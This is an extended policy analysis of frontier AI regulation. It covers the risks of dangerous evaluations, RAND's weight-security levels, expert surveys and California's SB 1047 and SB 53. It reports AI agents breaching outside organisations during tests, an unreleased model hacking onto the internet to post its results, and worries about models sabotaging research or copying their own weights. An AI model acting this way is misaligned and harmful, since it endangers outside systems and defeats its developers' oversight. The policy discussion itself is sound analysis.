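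The rules in Illinois and California deal mainly with money, forbidding payment that depends on the audit's result. But Illinois lets a company replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one the following year. The governor's panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors instead. A smaller change would be to require multi-year contracts and make a company publish its reasons for ending one early. That would protect an auditor from losing access immediately after a harsh report.

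Access also creates a security risk that concerns national-security advocates. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. But every evaluator with access to an unreleased model gives attackers another possible way to reach it, and a small nonprofit is likely to be an easier target than the developer. SB 813 sensibly requires the state to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend a verifier.

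### When the test does the damage

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that two of its Claude models and an internal model had got into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some of them as early as April. Harmful code from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Models also got into real organisations' systems during tests at Meta and Google that year. Counting the Hugging Face breach, four major developers have exposed outsiders to a danger they were trying to measure.

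Anthropic responded by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This was prudent, but outsiders learned less about the models while the tests were suspended.

These cases make it harder to call evaluation no-regret. To someone with worldview w, the net value of a test is roughly

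v_w = p × B − c − r × H

where p is the chance that the result changes a decision, B is the harm that the better decision prevents, c is the cost of the test, r is the chance that the test escapes its environment, and H is the harm if it does. Take some invented numbers. Let p be 0.1, c be 0.2, r be 0.02 and H be 20. Somebody who fears catastrophe might set B at 100, so the test is worth 9.4. Somebody who thinks the models are fairly harmless might set B at 5, and for them the test is worth −0.1.

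A sceptic about catastrophe could therefore reasonably oppose a dangerous hacking test, because they see its benefit as speculative and a breach of a hospital or bank during the test as an ordinary, present harm. Better containment can change their answer. If it cuts the chance of escape to 0.002 and raises the cost of the test to 0.3, the test's value becomes 0.16 for the sceptic and 9.66 for the other person.

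A good reply to the sceptic is that a model that attacks outsiders during a test might well have done so later in ordinary use, when nobody was studying it. The test at least gives the developer a chance to fix the problem, which raises B even for somebody who thinks catastrophe unlikely. But this depends on the developer noticing the attack. Newsom's order refers to agents that worked to hack other companies "in some instances undetected for months", and a test that nobody watches properly puts other people at risk without teaching the developer much.

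Evaluation is therefore no-regret only under certain conditions, and the following are probably enough. Before a dangerous test starts, the developer should have somebody outside the testing team confirm that the environment is isolated, and it should watch the test closely enough to stop it. If a test harms anyone, the developer should notify them promptly and pay for the damage. Evaluators need security good enough for the models they handle. The developer should also state in advance which results would make it delay or change a release, since the test has no benefit if p is zero. Tests for bias in a hiring program carry almost no risk of escape, so the stricter conditions need to apply only to tests in which a model could act on systems outside the laboratory.

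SB 315 requires none of this for the tests themselves. An Illinois auditor would examine a company's containment only if the company's framework covered it or the auditor judged it relevant, and might arrive a year after the mistake. An evaluator working inside the company could check the environment on the day of the test. That is a strong argument for a law requiring embedded evaluators, and even companies and people who doubt the catastrophic risks have reason to accept it, because a badly isolated test could affect their own systems.

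## Protecting model weights from theft

Audits and safety reports are useful only while a developer controls its model. If somebody steals a copy, the developer can't monitor how it is used, switch it off or fix faults that later tests reveal. All four constituencies therefore have some reason to want weights protected, and companies already want to prevent theft. But the security that companies would probably pay for anyway is designed to stop criminals. Stopping a determined foreign state would be much more expensive and would probably slow research.

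### What a thief gets

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next. Training sets the weights through a vast number of small adjustments, which is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

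The thief also escapes the developer's request filters and bans on abusive users, which don't affect a copy running on someone else's computers. The thief can also undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, for instance through "abliteration", a technique mentioned in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which helps defenders. Suppose a model occupies two terabytes and the hardware around it lets out at most one megabyte per second. A thief would need about 23 days to copy it over the network, which gives the company time to notice. The same limit would still allow roughly 170,000 words of ordinary text per second. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

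### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each based on the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or untargeted attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
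| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use weights without easily copying them |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

A company has to block every route to the weights, since strong encryption does little to stop a bribed engineer. The security levels (SLs) are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time.

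A speaker pointed out in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, that companies don't publish the levels they have reached. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, though that may be too high. It also says that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Reaching the model is not the same as copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to deal with misused access. The FAR.AI speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would fail RAND's benchmark for SL2.

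SL5 now has a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep the most dangerous models on a network with no connection to the outside world, and their weights in an even more isolated enclave inside a single building, where only approved code could run.

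### Who wants it and why

Companies guard weights as trade secrets, because a competitor who stole them would get the benefit of an enormous investment almost free. But this gives companies reason to pay for security only up to a level well below SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. It also argues that companies can't reach SL5 without governments, because only governments can provide things like counter-intelligence support against foreign infiltrators.

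National-security advocates want to keep advanced models from rival states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level, arguing that AI is becoming part of America's economy, defence and critical infrastructure. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, makes a more modest proposal that the National Security Agency (NSA) offer voluntary help with detecting threats to developers and data centres that hold frontier weights.

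Catastrophic-risk advocates worry both about who might use a stolen model and about what the model might do by itself. Lisa Thiergart directs the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the draft standard. According to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the task force wants to keep unsafe models from malicious states and other groups, and to contain loss of control while researchers work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). A model that copied itself to outside computers would be stealing its own weights. The draft standard treats such a model as a kind of disloyal insider, but leaves specific defences against it to a later version.

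Ethics and rights advocates have the least reason to campaign for this measure. A stolen model could help criminals commit fraud, but they can already download a free one, and securing weights doesn't make a hiring program less biased. Keeping weights secret can even make bias harder to find, because researchers can send questions to a closed model through the company's website but can't examine its inner workings or keep a copy to retest after the company updates it. Closed weights also let the company decide who may use the model and for what, and these advocates already think a few firms have too much power.

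Very strict security might also discourage whistleblowers. The draft standard calls for intensive monitoring of staff with the most sensitive access, and restrictions on them after they leave. These rules make sense when foreign agents may be recruiting employees, but a company could also use them to frighten someone who wants to report a danger. A law that required high security should therefore state that no security rule overrides an employee's right to speak to the authorities. This small addition would give rights advocates less reason to object.

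### The open-weight reply

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders need AI as capable as their attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. CBS News reports, for example, that when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so it used open models instead.

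This is a strong argument against banning open models, but not against guarding closed ones. Google, for example, signed the letter and keeps the weights of its Gemini models secret. It is harder to say how much theft protection achieves if a similar model will soon be free to download.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. IAPS estimates that China's AI industry is about seven or eight months behind the American frontier. Because Chinese developers have embraced open weights, open models probably trail closed ones by a similar amount, though the estimate compares countries rather than open and closed models.

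If so, perfect security would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year. That could still be valuable if companies and governments used the time to fix the software that a model can attack. The delay matters more for a model that can do AI research, because a thief could otherwise use those months to build a better one.

Protecting model weights is necessary for keeping a lead but not sufficient, because rivals can also catch up without stealing them. In distillation, a company asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Research ideas are even harder to protect. RAND's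 *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation.

### What SB 53 requires

Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a large frontier developer's framework must cover how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a required security level, so a company could comply by promising SL2 and delivering it. A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to promise anything, although its weights might be just as dangerous if stolen.

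SB 53 also doesn't define "unreleased". The sensible reading is that it covers all weights a company has not published, including those behind a public chatbot. But a company could argue that letting customers use a model counts as releasing it, which would leave many of the models most worth stealing outside the duty. Replacing "unreleased" with "unpublished" would remove the ambiguity.

SB 53's reporting rule is weaker, because a theft of weights becomes reportable only when it leads to death, injury, or harm on the scale the law defines as catastrophic. Suppose a foreign agency copies a model in March, the developer finds out in April, and a terrorist uses the model to kill someone in October. The developer would not have to report the theft in April, and it might never report the theft if it doesn't connect the killing with its model. Yet officials could do the most good in April, when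 they could warn other developers and try to trace the copy.

An earlier version of the bill analysed by the California Assembly had the same injury condition. At least one leading company would apparently accept a stricter rule. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the company's June proposal for legislation, would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. Legislators could copy that definition with little political risk.

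### Dangers inside the company

A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still use the model recklessly. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was supposed to keep its test results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them there. The article also warns that a model could quietly sabotage its developer's research, for example by altering a few numbers or burying an inconvenient result. Theft protection doesn't prevent such behavior, nor does it stop a company from releasing a model it should have withheld.

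At SL5, however, the two problems overlap, because a network with no outside connection keeps agents in as well as spies out. If OpenAI had run its July hacking tests on such a network, the agents would have found it far harder to reach Hugging Face. SL5 is therefore worth more to catastrophic-risk advocates than its name suggests, though it would do little about sabotage inside the network.

### How far support reaches

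Industry has taken part in planning for SL5. The draft standard acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though this doesn't mean they endorse all of it. The task force aims to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them activate it within six months of deciding to, but this doesn't commit any of them to adopting it.

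Strong security would make companies' work slower and less convenient, which explains the hesitation. RAND expected even SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Thiergart and colleagues would require companies to use encrypted physical drives to move large amounts of data between weight enclaves, and they acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

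Anthropic has been unusually open about its doubts. It recommends SL4 for the industry, according to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but Anthropic writes in that policy that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. In a May 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not given the same attention to physical security.

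Anthropic thinks AI systems might be able to automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as early as 2027. This is worrying because Thiergart and colleagues regard a company approaching that capability as a main reason to have SL5, and the task force's target date is at least a year later.

All the constituencies except ethics therefore seem to support requirements up to about SL3, and perhaps SL4 if every competitor has to comply. An SL5 requirement would be closer to a bridge measure, which two constituencies support and a third opposes. Security and catastrophic-risk advocates both have reasons to want it, but companies would probably resist a deadline, especially if they had to pay.

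Even security advocates might hesitate to support SL5, because they also want American companies to stay ahead. If those companies have an eight-month lead, a theft would erase it, and SL5 would slow them by two months, then SL5 protects the lead only if it reduces the chance of a theft by more than 25 percentage points. If SL5 slowed them by only two weeks, a reduction of about 6 points would be enough. These delays are hypothetical. Anthropic's prototypes could help measure the real ones, but its roadmap gives no figure for lost productivity.

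## How expert rankings compare with the consensus measures

SL5 security would cost companies more than they would willingly pay, so even a widely supported measure can leave out its most valuable part. People who prioritize the coalition can reply that the consensus measures still have high coverage, meaning that they provide most of the achievable risk reduction. Nobody seems to have measured coverage directly. The usual evidence is surveys of which measures experts think would help, and these can easily make coverage look better established than it is.

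### Agreement in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Schuett and colleagues asked 92 people at AI laboratories, universities and civil-society groups whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Fifty-one replied, and on average they agreed with every statement. At least 98 per cent agreed somewhat or strongly that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, hire outside auditors, restrict how people use their models, and pay testers to attack them in search of weaknesses. Because nearly all the respondents supported nearly all the measures, the results don't show which ones a legislator should put first. Someone who thinks a company should hire an auditor may also oppose a law requiring it.

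Uuk and colleagues asked a more useful question in a survey published in December 2024. They asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four systemic risks: failures of critical infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, large-scale discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The experts said whether they agreed that each measure would reduce each risk, so every measure has a range of results. Agreement ran from 62 to 87 per cent for third-party audits before release, from 70 to 91 per cent for incident reporting and security information sharing, and from 66 to 75 per cent for whistleblower protections. Five more measures completed the leading eight:

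- risk assessments before release;
- governance structures focused on risk, such as a risk committee of the board;
- "intolerable risk" thresholds, set by an outside body, that suspend development or release when a model crosses them;
- filters for dangerous requests and answers;
- outside assessment of how a company tests its models.

The experts also chose the combinations of measures they preferred. Incident reporting, third-party audits and risk assessments appeared most often, each in more than 40 per cent of the choices. This partly addresses the concern that people rate measures one at a time and ignore how they work together.

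By a simple count, five of the eight measures in the leading group (63 per cent) are consensus measures: incident reporting, whistleblower protection and three forms of model evaluation. Two other consensus measures, published safety reports and the protection of model weights, are not in the leading group.

### Catastrophe before and after mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent survey, asked experts to estimate the harm from AI risks. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited in 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.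 Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

They did this for two scenarios for the five years to 2030. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
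|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers) | 16.6% | 7% |

For these five risks, mitigation cut the estimated probability by about 39 to 58 per cent. Across the survey, 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent. The risks overlap, so these figures can't be added together.

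The experts' probability estimates are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do, and that worried people may be more likely to volunteer for such a survey. They mention forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though those tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths. For coverage, however, the proportion of the risk that mitigation removes matters more than the size of the estimates, and an expert who doubles every probability out of pessimism still reports the same proportion.

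Saeri and colleagues did not specify the pragmatic mitigations in their survey, so the results do not show that modest policy would remove about half the danger. They kept the description short on purpose, because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored people's answers. One expert may have pictured a law like SB 53, while another pictured licences for every large model. They also did not ask which mitigations would work, and recommend a separate Delphi study on that.

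The study also doesn't estimate how far the strongest achievable policy would reduce risk, which is needed to calculate coverage. On the generous assumption that the pragmatic package consists of the five consensus measures, it would cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by 9.5 percentage points, from 21.5 to 12 per cent. Coverage would then be 83 per cent (9.5 of 11.5 points) if the strongest achievable policy would cut the risk to 10 per cent, but only 49 per cent (9.5 of 19.5 points) if it would cut the risk to 2 per cent.

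Three of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Incident reporting and securing model weights do little to address them. Saeri and colleagues assign such problems largely to competition policy and labour protections, which rights advocates and unions have long wanted. The consensus measures therefore leave out some concerns of ethics advocates as well as some of people worried about rogue AI.

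### A panel that put audits near the bottom

A RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), produced a very different ranking. In January and February 2025, 24 American experts evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They thought the desirability and feasibility of most categories were uncertain, and by the end they had become more doubtful about feasibility. The two categories they found most promising were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors were among the least promising.

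The two surveys disagree less about audits than they appear to, because they asked different questions. Uuk and colleagues asked whether audits would reduce risk, whereas the RAND panel also considered whether they were desirable and feasible as policy. The panel's members thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for five to ten years. An expert could consistently answer in the first survey that audits work and in the second that no government will require them.

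In July 2026, about 17 months after the panel finished, Illinois made yearly audits compulsory, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel did think states were more likely than Washington to make progress, but its low feasibility rating for mandatory audits looks too pessimistic, at least for the limited kind that Illinois adopted.

For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts over two rounds in mid-2024, asking separately how desirable and how probable certain developments were. The experts tended to think that the policies they most wanted, such as a larger role for citizens, were less likely and less feasible. Combining the two answers into one ranking would have moved these policies down without showing why.

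The European panel also agreed that whether AI regulation lasts will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its original scope or technical details. This is a good reason to be careful when scoring laws by the measures they contain.

### The leading measures in four texts

Such a score is still useful for checking whether legislators have adopted what experts endorsed. The table compares Uuk and colleagues' eight leading measures with two state laws, the EU Code of Practice and the White House accord of September 2026. Companies can sign the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. The accord, a voluntary agreement with six technology companies, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

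"Present" means the text includes the measure in roughly the form the experts rated, even if no court could enforce it. "Weaker" means the text includes a narrower measure or leaves the crucial choice to the company.

| Leading measure | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before release | Absent | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
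| Incident reporting and security information sharing | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Absent |
| Whistleblower protections | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Absent |
| Risk assessments before release | Weaker | Present | Weaker | Absent |
| Risk-focused governance structures | Weaker | Present | Weaker | Present |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds set by outsiders | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Absent |
| Input and output filters | Absent | Weaker | Absent | Absent |
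| Outside assessment of testing procedures | Absent | Weaker | Weaker | Absent |

Of the 32 entries, three are present in full, 19 are weaker and ten are absent. The Code fully includes two of the eight leading measures, the accord includes one, and neither state law includes any. The Illinois law gets the same marks as SB 53 except where its yearly audit helps. There it is marked "weaker", because the audit need not take place before release or involve testing the model.

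Some of these marks are debatable. The Code calls for independent evaluators, for example, but exempts a company if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched and found nobody qualified. It mentions filters as one of several possible safeguards. On whistleblowers, SB 53 gives its new protections only to staff with safety duties, while the Code treats a promise not to retaliate as a sign of a healthy safety culture. Counting whistleblower protection as present in both state laws and in the Code would give six entries out of 32, or 19 per cent.

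The accord's single full mark shows the weakness of scoring by content. The accord gets credit for a board committee and internal controls, although nobody can take a company to court for neglecting them. SB 53 gets no full marks, but its penalties and reporting duties are enforceable, and it may well do more than the accord to reduce risk.

Incident reporting is uncommon elsewhere too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information available up to the end of August to assess 24 countries, and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting risk incidents and sharing near misses. Yet up to 91 per cent of the experts in Uuk and colleagues' study agreed that incident reporting and information sharing would reduce a systemic risk.

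### Why agreement is weak evidence of coverage

The share of experts who agree that a measure helps is a poor guide to how much it helps. Suppose 90 per cent of a panel think incident reporting would cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 per cent, 60 per cent think a strict threshold would cut it by 20 per cent, and the rest in each case think the measure would do nothing. Incident reporting would rank 30 percentage points higher on agreement, but the panel's average estimate of the reduction would be 0.9 per cent for incident reporting and 12 per cent for the threshold.

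Counting measures has the same problem. The 63 per cent figure assumes that all eight measures are worth the same. If the outside-set threshold were worth as much as the other seven combined, and those seven were worth the same as each other, the five consensus measures would provide only 36 per cent of the benefit.

Experts also rate a measure as they imagine it, so their endorsement doesn't extend to a weaker version that legislators pass. The incident reporting that Uuk and colleagues described included near misses, most of which SB 53 leaves out. The thresholds they described were set outside the company, whereas SB 53 lets each company choose its own. In the formula for the coalition's value, this weakening counts as dilution, unless coverage was estimated from the enacted text, which already reflects it.

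The imagined version of a policy usually includes a competent and independent regulator, which many experts don't expect. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts on the future of AI. Their main concerns included regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the officials meant to oversee them, and almost 70 per cent expected frontier laboratories to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035.

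The results also depend on which experts were asked. The European panel had only two industry members in its first round and one in its second. Several of its members worried more about near- and mid-term harms than about extinction, and when asked about risks to democratic societies, 55 per cent were especially concerned about concentrated power. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, partly through a public self-nomination form. Neither group represents the four constituencies, so high agreement among its members doesn't show that a measure has broad political support. The RAND panel was also so small that each member made up about 4 per cent of it.

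Experts can rank only the measures a questionnaire lists, so a ranking could leave out a valuable measure for responding to disasters. Most of Uuk and colleagues' leading measures deal with prevention, apart from incident reporting. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies also concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. It proposes a public registry in which each of them would file a plan for specified emergencies, stating what would trigger action and what they would do.

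### How the stronger provisions ranked

Coverage also depends on how valuable catastrophe-specific provisions are, meaning those that would lose nearly all their support if nobody believed in catastrophic AI risk. The surveys include only a few measures that nearly fit this definition, and the results for them are mixed.

Uuk and colleagues' intolerable-risk thresholds are the best example, because they would stop a company from developing or releasing a model. The experts ranked them in the top eight, alongside much milder measures. But the experts were also considering discrimination and damage to democracy, so their support was not purely a response to catastrophic risk. A rights advocate could want a red line against mass surveillance without wanting one against automated AI research.

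Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey agreed on average with all 50 statements, including one that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In the RAND study, though, government-imposed restrictions on actors ranked in the least promising group. These results suggest that many experts think companies should stop in dangerous circumstances but doubt that governments can or should make them. However, the two studies used different panels and questions, and the RAND experts answered more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so their doubts are poor evidence of how they would rate California's proposed shutdown power now.

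None of these results quantifies the benefit of a shutdown power or a cap on automated AI research. The surveys support the claim that several consensus measures would help if governments adopted them in strong form, but not the illustrative coverage figure of 0.7 used earlier or any other specific number.

A better survey would show experts the text of a law such as SB 53 and ask for the probability of one clearly defined catastrophe with and without it. It would then add a shutdown power and a cap on automated research, separately and together, and ask again. Afterwards, it would ask whether each measure could pass. Suppose the average estimate were 10 per cent with no law, 9 per cent with the consensus measures, and 6 per cent with both additions as well. The consensus measures would then cover a quarter of the total reduction in risk, even if every expert agreed that they help.

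## Provisions that only catastrophic risk justifies

Shutdown powers and caps on automated research may provide much of the risk reduction that the consensus measures leave out, but they are hard for a coalition to pass. California's legislature passed some such provisions in SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 kept little of them a year later. In 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees, including some company leaders, asked for the means to slow the whole industry down.

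### The removal test

A provision is catastrophe-specific if almost nobody would spend time and money fighting for it once everyone stopped believing that AI could kill large numbers of people or permanently escape human control. This test assumes that people would still worry about ordinary hacking, espionage, discrimination and lost jobs.

The test measures a provision's support, not its merit. A cap on automated research could be the most valuable AI law ever passed and still be catastrophe-specific. The results below are judgements about a situation nobody can observe.

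| Provision | Who would still fight for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Organisations that use AI systems, cybersecurity agencies | Borderline |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Security agencies, for models that help hackers | Borderline |
| Limits on how a company uses its own models internally | Almost nobody | Catastrophe-specific |
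| Government licences to train models above a computing threshold | Some security officials, perhaps large companies that want fewer rivals | Borderline |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human input) | Almost nobody | Catastrophe-specific |
| International checks that countries are keeping to a slowdown | Almost nobody | Catastrophe-specific |

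A hospital wants to be able to turn off a scheduling agent that is deleting appointments, and a cybersecurity agency wants to be able to stop a model that criminals have hijacked. Neither needs the power to stop a model's training, which SB 1047 included in its definition of a "full shutdown". They might even oppose some shutdowns, since turning off a model that helps run a power grid could cause a blackout, a risk that SB 1047 would have required developers to take into account.

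The federal government has already blocked releases for security reasons. In 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Officials can evidently want to stop a release even if they aren't worried about rogue AI. But an agency that can already block a particular model has little reason to lobby for a general ban.

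Rights advocates gain little from limiting a company's internal use of a model, because an unreleased model doesn't reject job applicants or defraud customers. Security officials may prefer fast internal research, to stay ahead of China. They would have no use for a slowdown, but they might want some of the technology for verifying one, such as chips that report their location, because it would also help them enforce export controls.

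### What survived from SB 1047

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill's co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, the household-income group that later sponsored SB 53, according to a California State Senate press release. Several of the largest developers opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress intervened, which is unusual for a state bill, Pho reports.

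The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the enacted law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The last column lists objections to particular provisions, some of them raised against SB 53. A dash means opponents mostly objected to the bill as a whole.

| SB 1047 | SB 53 | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must be able to carry out a full shutdown | Dropped | Critics worried about open-source models |
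| No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped | Newsom, who thought the bill too strict about basic uses |
| The same ban for internal use, except training and evaluation | Weakened to confidential summaries of risk assessments | – |
| Operators of large computing clusters must identify customers who could train such a model | Dropped | – |
| A Board of Frontier Models approves updated thresholds | Dropped; a state department gives yearly advice | Anthropic, to an earlier body with wider powers |
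| Yearly outside audit | Dropped | Trade associations |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Weakened to 15 days and mostly actual harm | Chamber of Progress, which found evasion of control too abstract |
| Security for weights that takes account of sophisticated attackers | Weakened to a description of the company's practices | – |
| Protection for any employee who reports an unreasonable risk, even a legal one | Weakened to safety staff and catastrophic dangers | – |
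| Penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% | Weakened to $1 million per violation | Anthropic, to penalties before any harm |
| Published safety plan | Kept, with looser rules on content | California Chamber of Commerce, which preferred existing model cards |
| Threshold of 10^26 computing operations | Kept | Newsom and the California Chamber of Commerce |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Kept | – |

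SB 1047's liability clauses also disappeared, and the maximum penalties shrank. SB 1047 initially covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or versions that cost more than $10 million to adapt. For a model in the first group, the maximum penalty for a first violation was at least $10 million, ten times SB 53's limit. But SB 1047's penalties applied only when a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, whereas a company can owe SB 53's penalty for failing to publish a document.

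Senator Wiener says the veto of SB 1047 was a mistake, according to Pho. The Hugging Face breach gives his view some support. The bill would have required a developer to report a model that acted on its own if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Its ban on risky internal use would probably have done less, because it exempted "reasonable evaluation" and OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities when the agents got out. For the ban to apply, a court would have had to decide that a test with such poor isolation was unreasonable.

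### Whether these provisions fall first

The record roughly fits the claim that catastrophe-specific provisions are dropped first. SB 53 kept no restriction on internal use, only a duty to summarise the risks. It also dropped the two borderline restrictions, on release and shutdown, but kept the public computing cluster, which unions and universities wanted for reasons other than catastrophic risk.

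New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way. The bill that passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to amendments based largely on SB 53. The amended act drops the ban and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office to oversee developers. This is only weak confirmation, because New York was partly copying California. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

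Outside audits fit the claim less well, because all four constituencies had some reason to want them and California dropped them anyway. But audits returned in Illinois within a year, while a shutdown requirement returned to California's agenda only after AI agents attacked other companies.

Cost explains why audits were dropped and perhaps why the release ban was too, since a company that couldn't release a finished model might lose most of what it spent on training. Cost is a poor explanation for dropping the shutdown requirement, because the bill covered only copies that the developer controlled, and a company can usually already turn off a model it runs on its own servers.

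Vagueness is no better an explanation. "Unreasonable risk" is vague, and a company could not be sure that a court would agree with its judgement. But the definition of a full shutdown was one of the clearest in the bill, and SB 53 has a vague test of its own, since companies must decide whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message, among other reasons, that regulating only the largest models might give the public a "false sense of security", because small ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. Both objections also apply to SB 53, which he signed a year later. It uses the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill, reserves its main duties for large companies, and does not consider the setting in which a system is used.

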